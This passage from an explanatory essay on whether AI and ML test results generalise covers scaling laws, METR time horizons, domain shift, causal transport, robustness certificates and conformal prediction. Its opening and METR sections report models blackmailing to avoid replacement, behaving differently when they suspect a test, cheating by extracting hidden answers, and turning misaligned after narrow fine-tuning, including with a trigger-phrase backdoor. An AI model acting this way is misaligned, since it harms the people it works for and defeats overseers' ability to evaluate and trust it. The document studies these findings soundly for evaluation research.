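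All this assumes that recognising a test changes what a model does. It may not, just as a student doesn't get better at long division by noticing that the sheet is an exam. But some evidence suggests a large effect. In 2025 Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional office where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Because these were separate runs of the same scenario, something else in the reasoning could have caused both the remark and the choice. Apollo Research and OpenAI altered the reasoning directly and found causal evidence that awareness of a test made covert misbehaviour rarer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with the model, describes a similar experiment on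 internal activity. Suppressing the patterns associated with suspicion of a test increased misbehaviour in some cases but not in all.

However, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. The model still cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. Awareness of the evaluation clearly didn't make it behave well, and may have encouraged the cheating if the model treated the tasks as games with a score.

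The objection is fairly strong for tests of ability, where a model usually has no reason to hold back. For tests of honesty or obedience, the interventions are evidence against it, and testers have started to take this into account. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the model remarked on being tested so often in early trials that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend. METR concludes from GPT-5.6 Sol that it might worry more if a later model showed far less bad behaviour, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

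### Fine-tuning on one task, changes everywhere

Companies often fine-tune a model after testing it, training it a little further on examples of a particular job. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that such narrow training can have very broad effects.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised dictators, recommended dangerous acts or argued that AI should enslave humanity. The table gives the share of such answers on eight selected questions.

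| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 20% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code that users requested for a security class | close to 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code only after a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | about 50% |
| The same model, tested without the phrase | under 0.1% |

On a wider set of questions, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time, so the 20% partly reflects the choice of questions. The change is still far too large for tests of the original model to cover. If testers had seen no misaligned answers in 1,000 tries before fine-tuning, the rule of three would have put the original model's rate below 0.3%, but that bound would not have applied to the fine-tuned model.

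In the security-class version, the assistant's code had the same kind of flaws and only the users' reasons differed, so the flawed code alone can't explain the result. A natural reading is that training made the model more like an assistant who deceives people, and that this also affected its other answers. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this reading. It identified patterns of internal activity that became stronger after such training, including one associated with morally dubious characters in text. Artificially strengthening that pattern made a model give more misaligned answers, and weakening it had the opposite effect. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to largely restore normal behaviour.

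In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why the effect spreads unevenly. They tried several training schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. That could help testers decide which questions to repeat first, but a partial prediction can't replace asking them again.

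Most fine-tuning probably has no such effect, and training on secure code, for example, did not. But developers can't assume that old test results still hold just because the new training data is narrow. For the model with the trigger phrase, even repeating the old tests would have found almost nothing unless they included the phrase.

### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

A successor differs more from the tested model than a fine-tuned copy does, but its loss is highly predictable. The loss measures how well a language model predicts the next token in a text, which is what it learns to do during its main training. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that p is typically about e^−2, or 14%.

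When developers train models of increasing size N on ample data, the loss closely follows a curve of the form

L(N) = E + A / N^α

Here E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a writer will put next. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

ln(L − E) = ln A − α ln N

which is a straight line in ln N. Suppose models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters have losses of 2.5, 2.1 and 1.9. The second improvement is half the first. If each further tenfold increase again halves the improvement, the loss will be 1.8 at 10 billion parameters and will level off at 1.7. Developers can thus estimate the loss of an expensive model before they pay for it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of computer code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

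These fits work while the larger model is a scaled-up version of the smaller ones, but they can mislead when the training method changes. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, matched the training schedule to the amount of data, and concluded that model size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with as much computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task.

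The limit E is also hard to determine from models far above it. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with D for the number of training tokens, was

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the data from a graph in the Chinchilla paper, fitted the same kind of formula to it, and got different constants. For a model with Chinchilla's size and amount of training data, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.94 and the new one predicts 1.97. For unlimited size and data, they predict 1.69 and 1.82. The two formulas nearly agree for models close to those tested and differ more for models far beyond them.

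Even a correct prediction of a model's loss doesn't establish what the model will be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses losses that OpenAI published for its own models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, which this loss doesn't measure. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during that period and admits that it used little held-out text. Still, a forecast of ability based on these losses alone would have predicted very little progress over those years.

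### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Forecasts of ability would be especially unreliable if abilities appeared abruptly. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some do. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which means nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On one test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while the 13-billion-parameter version did much better.

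Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right independently with probability p, and the test accepts only a perfect answer. The score is then p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
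| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady improvement in p would look like a long period of failure followed by sudden success. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. Small test sets also make improvement look more sudden, because a model with a success rate of 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions.

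This explains a good deal, but people who need a sum done want every digit right, so for them the jump is real. In this example, they could have predicted it by measuring p in small models, extending its curve and raising the result to the tenth power. However, this calculation magnifies errors in p. Forecasting 93% instead of 95% lowers the predicted score from 60% to 48%.

Some jumps remain under smoother scoring. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and then improved, even by measures that give partial credit. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from the results of much smaller models. But on a task that involved judging past decisions without being swayed by their outcomes, earlier models had become worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Schaeffer and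 colleagues' argument is a good reason to check the scoring before believing in a jump, but it is weak evidence that every ability will improve smoothly.

### METR's time horizon

Since 2025 many forecasts of AI progress have relied on the 50% time horizon, a measure that doesn't depend on the scores of any one benchmark. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

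The calculation starts with people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that contractors attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, uses the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

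P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and b describes how steeply success falls. To find the 80% horizon, set P(t) to 0.8. Then (t/h)^b must equal ¼, so

t = h × (¼)^(1/b)

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, according to a forum post by tdo (2025). These estimates imply that b is about 0.8. On a curve this shallow, a task must be more than 80% shorter for the chance of success to rise from 50% to 80%. If b were 3 and the 50% horizon were the same, the 80% horizon would be 86 minutes.

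| Task length for a person | Success rate for GPT-5 implied by the curve |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

METR declines to make the extrapolation in the first row. Measuring a 99% horizon reliably would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

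At the other end of the scale, there are too few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. As models became able to do most of the suite, the results came to depend on the few long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

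GPT-5.6 Sol made the difficulty much worse by cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
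| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

If a model honestly solves four tasks out of ten, cheats on four and fails two, its success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 67% when the cheating attempts are discarded and 80% when cheating counts as success. Discarding them biases the rate upward if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, because this removes many tasks it would have failed. In METR's case, doing so also left several of the most informative long tasks without any data.

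The appropriate rule depends on the claim. A company that wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure, while someone worried about models that get around restrictions might count it as evidence of skill. METR calls none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is reasonable, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it can't serve as independent support for it.

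### Forecasts from different parts of the same record

The horizon of the leading models has grown roughly exponentially, and METR has published a doubling time for each of three periods. The table projects growth at each of these rates from late November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours.

| Models used in the fit | Doubling time | After 2½ months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
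|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 6.5 hours | 18 hours | 66 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 7.5 hours | 35 hours | 240 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 9.1 hours | 87 hours | 1,510 hours |

After two years, the forecasts range from less than two working weeks to about nine months of full-time work. Choosing a period requires judging whether growth has permanently sped up, and the recent period needed to judge this contains the fewest models.

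Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, candidly describes making that judgement. In January 2026 she used the long-run trend to estimate a leading horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised her central forecast to 24 hours in case growth had accelerated. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and she decided that she had been much too conservative. She may well have been right, but the measurement alone couldn't establish it, because the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains all three of the table's forecasts for 2½ months. In June the three trends predicted about 11, 15 and 26 hours, again all within METR's interval, which was 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol with cheating counted as failure.

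The doubling time also depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same. Errors in the recorded human times seem to affect it less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as recorded, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the proportional error increased with task length. ErnestScribbler notes that this could have happened if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't rule out.

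Human time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty for the AI systems barely rose. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed that easy stretch after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023. Some of the rapid growth since then may therefore reflect the uneven scale rather than faster improvement. The later part of the record should be less affected.

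METR defends the exponential form by arguing that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that growth shows no sign of slowing. It also says the data can't reveal a future slowdown, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and tiny differences in the measurements would lead to very different estimates of the level at which growth stops.

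Estimates of acceleration depend on which period is treated as normal. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company's index of model capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio, and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

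### From benchmark tasks to real work

That last caution applies to the time horizon too. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while much real work has neither. To reduce this difference, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the newest version of the measure, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the press coverage.) Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, and the models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

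OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed its own researchers' real tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents' 50% horizon on this work was therefore only about two hours. Their success rate also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so a single horizon would be a poor guide to how well they do either kind of work.

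In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmark trends badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's work, after a generous adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google's. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

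Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's times are for people new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. At a tenfold difference, the same task would count as ten hours in METR's suite and one hour at OpenAI, and the remaining gap would be a factor of three or four. The benchmark figures are also estimates from a general index of capability, and METR hadn't measured these models' horizons directly. Naam's claim that a benchmark horizon can't be read as the length of job one can safely hand over is better supported.

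He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the forecasts. OpenAI's table suggests how this can happen while success rates double. If we treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range, and fit METR's type of curve through them, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 133 in October. That means it doubles roughly every five months, which is close to the benchmark's pace. The 80% horizon only rises from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve became shallower. These 80% estimates are rough, since they lie well below the shortest tasks in the table and each curve depends on just two points. But a researcher who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time may have noticed little improvement over those seven months, even though the length of task it could complete with 50% success more than doubled.

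## What can justify a claim that goes beyond the tests?

A model's success on benchmark tasks supports a claim about a company's real work only if the two kinds of task are alike in the ways that matter, and the benchmark score can't show whether they are. Likewise, the drone's landings at 10 m/s can't show what happens at 15 m/s. To reach either conclusion, developers have to add an assumption to the test results, perhaps about the causes of success, the shape of a function or the conditions in which people will use the system. Developers can check some of these assumptions easily, but checking others requires the data they hoped to do without.

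### Measuring the distance to new conditions

A developer might hope to calculate how much worse a classifier will do in new conditions from how different those conditions are. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this kind. It applies to a classifier h chosen from some class, such as all linear rules on a given set of features:

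error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + D + λ

Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of cases in the old conditions and some share in the new ones. D is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair in the class. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of old-condition and new-condition errors that any single classifier in the class reaches.

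To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the smallest total error across the old and new conditions. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most D higher than in the old conditions. In the old conditions, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The new error of h is therefore at most its old error, plus D, plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors in both conditions.

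In the skin-lesion example, suppose the class contains only the ink rule and the appearance rule. At the first hospital, the ink rule misclassifies 10% of lesions and the appearance rule 20%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 26% of lesions. At the second hospital there is no ink, so the ink rule classifies every lesion as harmless, while the appearance rule classifies half of them as cancerous. The rules now disagree on 50%, so D, which can be calculated from unlabelled photographs, is 24 points.

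The ink rule's old error and D add up to 34%. But both rules' true errors at the second hospital depend on which lesions there are cancerous, which can't be determined from the photographs alone. If half are cancerous, the appearance rule may still be wrong about only 20% of the lesions. If none are, it is wrong about the 50% that it calls cancerous.

| | Half the lesions are cancerous | None is cancerous |
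|---|---|---|
| Ink rule's true error at the second hospital | 50% | 0% |
| Appearance rule's true error at the second hospital | 20% | 50% |
| Best joint error, λ | 40% | 10% |
| Bound on the ink rule's error | 74% | 44% |

In the first case, a developer who left out λ would have promised an error of at most 34% for a rule that is wrong half the time. The photographs and the rules' answers are the same in both columns, so the developer cannot work out which value of λ to use from unlabelled photographs and needs diagnoses from the second hospital.

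Ben-David and colleagues tried the approach on Amazon reviews, where a classifier had to decide whether a review was positive. To estimate the distance between two kinds of product, they trained another classifier to tell their reviews apart. The better it did, the greater the estimated distance. The estimate correlated well with the error from training on one kind of product and testing on another. But it was useless as a numerical limit on that error, because the distance alone could be well above one half, the error rate of blind guessing. This happened with book or DVD reviews as the old data and clothing reviews as the new. They also left out the theorem's allowance for sampling error because they had many unlabelled reviews. For 5,000 reviews of each kind and the 1,600 words and word pairs they used as features, that allowance works out to about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed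 1.

They treated λ as negligible for this task because words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product. That is plausible, though "unpredictable" may be praise for a novel and a complaint about a deep fryer. Ben-David and colleagues point out that, in general, a developer with enough labels from the new conditions to estimate λ wouldn't need to rely on the old data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 diagnosed lesions from the second hospital would be enough to measure the ink rule's error there to within 10 points, which is far more useful than either bound in the table. The theorem's practical value is that it identifies what must be true for old results to carry over.

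### Knowing why the conditions differ

A developer who knows the cause of a difference can sometimes correct for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when researchers can apply the results of an experiment in one population to another population in which they can only observe. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know how the treatment would work in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is

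P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), added up over all ages z

The left side is the probability of outcome y in New York if everyone there received treatment x. The first factor on the right comes from the trial, and the second is the share of New Yorkers of age z.

Suppose that 80% of treated people under 50 recover, and 40% of treated people who are older. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the average recovery rate there is 68%. If only 40% of people in New York are under 50, the formula gives a rate of 56% there.

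Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. In Los Angeles, everyone over 50 is highly proficient and nobody younger is, so the trial shows 80% recovery among the less proficient and 40% among the rest. In New York, 60% of people are highly proficient. If that is because New Yorkers are older, the expected recovery rate there is still 56%. But if ages are the same in both cities and New Yorkers simply learn languages sooner, the difference in proficiency doesn't affect recovery, and the expected rate is 68%. Both explanations fit the recorded data. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over is a causal question, which can't be answered from statistics on the recorded variables.

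Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to show the assumption in a diagram. Their selection diagrams show each variable with arrows from its causes, plus a square pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. In the first example, a square points at age and none points at recovery, which means the researcher assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. If squares point at every variable, no result from the trial carries over. A critic can see from the diagram exactly what to dispute, though the diagram doesn't make the assumption true. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest that fear of such criticism is one reason researchers rarely spell out what would justify carrying a result over, and prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

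Before it expands to a windier region, the drone company could use the same formula to estimate the crash rate there, weighting the rate it measured at each wind speed by how often that speed occurs in the new region. This assumes that a landing at 8 m/s is equally risky in both places, which would be false if the new region's wind is gustier at the same average speed. The company could check this by measuring gusts at the new sites. The formula also requires a measured crash rate for every wind speed that occurs there, so it can't be used to estimate the risk at 15 m/s.

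### Restricting the form of the function

To extrapolate to a new value of a variable, or even to a new combination of familiar values, developers have to assume something about the function itself. Suppose the drone lands 5 cm from the centre of the pad in still air with no payload, 9 cm away with 2 kg in still air, and 15 cm away in a 10 m/s wind with no payload. If the effects of wind and weight simply add, then in a 10 m/s wind with 2 kg it will land

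15 + 9 − 5 = 19 cm

from the centre. That landing is outside the convex hull of the three tests, and the assumption that the effects add is all that supports the prediction. It would be wrong if a heavily loaded drone had too little spare thrust to fight the wind. In 2022 Dong and Ma proved that learned models of this additive form can extrapolate to new combinations, given a further condition on how the features vary together.

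Without some restriction there is no such guarantee. According to Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, Dong and Ma also showed that two neural networks with only two layers can agree perfectly on one distribution and behave very differently on a wider one. Shen and Meinshausen themselves identify a less obvious source of information about a function outside its observed range, which is the noise in the data. Statisticians usually assume that noise enters after the function:

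Y = g(X) + η

Here X is the recorded input, Y the output and η the noise. Shen and Meinshausen consider noise that enters before it:

Y = g(X + η)

For the drone, X could be the average wind speed that a weather station records, and X + η could be the speed of the gust that hits the drone at touchdown. Some landings recorded at 10 m/s then show how the drone behaves in a 12 m/s gust.

Suppose that g always rises, the recorded inputs run from 0 to 10, and the noise added to them is evenly spread between −2 and 2. At a recorded input of 10, the outputs run from g(8) to g(12), and the output that exceeds three quarters of the others is g(11). The data thus reveal g up to 12, although no recorded input is above 10, and more widely spread noise would reveal it further. Engression can use this information because it fits the whole distribution of outputs for each input, whereas ordinary regression,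 which estimates only the average or a particular quantile, can't use it in the same way.

Developers can partly check where the noise enters. Noise that enters before the function makes the outputs scatter more widely where the function is steeper, while noise that enters afterwards scatters them equally everywhere. Shen and Meinshausen report that many real data sets fit the first pattern. They also show that, for the quadratic models they analyse, engression defaults to a straight line when the noise enters afterwards, so its error is moderate rather than arbitrary. But the data in this example contain no information about g beyond 12, so a check within the range can't reveal whether g turns downwards past that point.

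### Predictions from physics

Engineers trust some functions well beyond the range of their measurements because physics determines the functions' form. Computer simulations of physical processes build in principles such as the conservation of mass, so measurements only have to determine what the equations leave open. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) illustrates the practice with falling balls. Researchers make 12 drops, using a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball, from heights of up to 60 metres. They want to predict how long a softball, which they have not tested, would take to fall 100 metres.

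The model has two unknowns, the acceleration due to gravity and a coefficient of air friction. Before the drops, the researchers allow gravity to be between 8 and 12 metres per second squared and the friction coefficient to be between 0.2 and 2. Each pair of values gives a predicted fall time for the softball, and the spread of these times measures the uncertainty. The 12 drops rule out most of the pairs and narrow the prediction considerably. If someone only wants to know whether the fall will take more than 10 seconds, even the original ranges may be good enough.

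The narrower prediction still assumes that the model holds for a softball at 100 metres. A softball's radius and density lie inside the triangle formed by the three tested balls, so the prediction interpolates in those properties but extrapolates in height. The softball also has a different surface, and experience suggests that air friction depends on a ball's smoothness and speed, while the model uses a single coefficient for every drop. Gravity is the well-established part of the model, and the friction term is a convenient summary of complicated airflow. The National Research Council describes a cautious domain that includes only the three tested balls at the tested heights and a more generous one that includes any ball inside the triangle. It acknowledges that how to widen the uncertainty for a case outside the chosen domain was an open question.

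For the drone, physics can support part of the claim about 15 m/s. Engineers can calculate the force of the wind and check whether the motors have enough thrust to resist it. No law of physics determines which commands a learned controller will send to those motors, so this calculation can show that a safe landing is possible but not that the controller will perform one.

### Proofs about a network

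Mathematicians can prove some things about a learned system without any assumption about the world. Randomised smoothing does this for image classifiers. Instead of classifying an image once, the system adds random noise to every pixel value many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would get the label "cat". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the system's answer then stays "cat" for every image within a distance of

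R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, and R is the certified radius.

To see why, imagine that an attacker changes the image, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The change does the most damage if a flat boundary separates "cat" from the other labels and the cloud moves straight towards it. Since a share p of the cloud starts on the "cat" side, the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre. "Cat" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

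Developers can't try every noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample. If all n copies in the sample get the same label, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is at least 1 − 3/n. The table uses a σ of 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Noisy copies, all labelled "cat" | p is at least | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 99.997% | 1.00 |

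These radii are small for a large image. If an attacker changes each of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph by the smallest step an image file can record, the photograph moves a distance of 1.52. Certifying that distance at this noise level would take about 5 billion noisy copies. A larger σ would extend the radius, but the network would then have to recognise the cat under much heavier noise.

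The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can have a large certified radius. The mathematics is sound, but using it to claim safety on the road means assuming that real disturbances are as small as the certified ones. Developers can check that assumption by measuring real images, and it is false for rain and fog, which change an image by far more than the certified distances. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation, makes the same criticism of robustness research in general.

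Other methods analyse the network itself. A simple one calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper limits on each unit's value for all images in a region. These limits quickly become too loose. If two units both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but separate limits on the two units allow anything from −1 to 1. A verifier can tighten the limits by splitting the problem into cases, for example with a particular ReLU unit on or off, but 30 successive splits can produce a billion cases.

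The computation required limits the method to small networks. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the leading method in a 2023 competition as a significant advance, but researchers still tested such methods on MNIST, CIFAR and other collections of small images. The report judges current verification to be orders of magnitude behind the best perception models. It considers it infeasible to scale existing methods enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. To deal with weather, it suggests that developers could train a generative model to produce realistic fog or rain, then verify the classifier against everything that model can produce. The proof would depend on how well the generated weather matches real weather, which people can at least examine.

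### Prediction sets and their guarantee

A system can also make a weaker claim about each case by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction makes the set large enough to contain the right answer with a stated probability, whatever model produced the predictions. Suppose developers have 99 labelled images that they didn't use for training. For each image, they calculate a score that is higher when the model gave the correct label a lower probability, and they sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a new image, the system lists every label whose score is no higher than the 90th score.

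The list contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its correct label's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, and the list omits that label only if its score ranks in the last 10. This argument requires the 100 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet that condition. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the lists will then be long.

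It is an average over cases, like the guarantee of a held-out test, and a shift in conditions can break it. Suppose the drone uses such lists to identify what is on a landing pad. The lists contain the right answer for 98% of dry pads but only 18% of wet ones. If 10% of the developers' images show wet pads, the average is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%

and the guarantee is correct. In a rainy season when half the pads are wet, the average falls to 58%. Developers who knew how the mix would change could reweight their images to restore the average, by the same reasoning that Pearl and Bareinboim applied to age.

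The National Academies therefore want developers to calibrate uncertainty for the conditions after deployment. This is easy in some uses. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can check its prediction within seconds, so it can keep adjusting its predictions to current conditions. A system that predicts which skin lesions are cancerous may not receive a diagnosis until much later, and may never receive one for lesions it classifies as harmless.

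### Restricting how people use the system

Developers who can't support a broad claim can make a narrower one and restrict the system to match. The drone company can't show that its controller lands safely in 15 m/s wind, but it can add a few lines of ordinary software that send the drone back to base whenever the wind exceeds 10 m/s. It then has to show only that the wind sensor works, that the software triggers the return correctly and that the drone can fly home in strong wind, all of which engineers know how to check.

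Safety engineers have long restricted a system's domain. George Pappas, who chaired the committee behind the National Academies report, contrasts this practice with the machine-learning community's goal of a model that works in every environment. He also notes in Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems want about one error in a billion.

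A narrow operational design domain limits where the system may act, and a monitor checks whether the system is still inside those limits and whether an input looks unfamiliar. A guard checks the system's output and blocks dangerous actions. For the drone, it might block any command that would cause a tilt of more than 30 degrees. Monitors and guards both depend on the system having something safe to do instead. A car can slow down and take more pictures when its prediction of what is ahead is uncertain, but a drone with a nearly empty battery may only be able to land.

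*Science of Safe AI* also observes that monitors usually have no access to the right answer while the system is running. A monitor can tell that the wind is above 10 m/s, but it can't compare the controller's view of the landing pad with the truth. Guards most often rely on the assumption that they fail independently of the system they protect. If the controller issues one dangerous command per 1,000 landings and the guard misses one dangerous command in 1,000, independent failures would let through only one per million landings. But if a tenth of the dangerous commands came from a faulty tilt sensor that also misled the guard, about one landing in 10,000 would let a dangerous command through, a hundred times as many. Developers can look for shared sensors and training data, but they may overlook some.

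Staged deployment limits how many people depend on the system at first. The company might begin with ten drones in one town, then a hundred in the region, then the whole country. Each stage also tests the system under real operating conditions, so the company can observe what it previously had to extrapolate. After 1,000 customer landings without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the crash rate in that town. Each expansion assumes that the next customers resemble the earlier ones, and the company can check this as results arrive. The method suits failures that people can recover from. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise consider relying on recovery unsuitable for systems whose failure would be irreversible.

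The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) combines several of these restrictions in its 2024 guidance for machine learning that assists human crews or works alongside them. It asks manufacturers to define an operational design domain for the learned component itself and to monitor whether the component's inputs stay within that domain.

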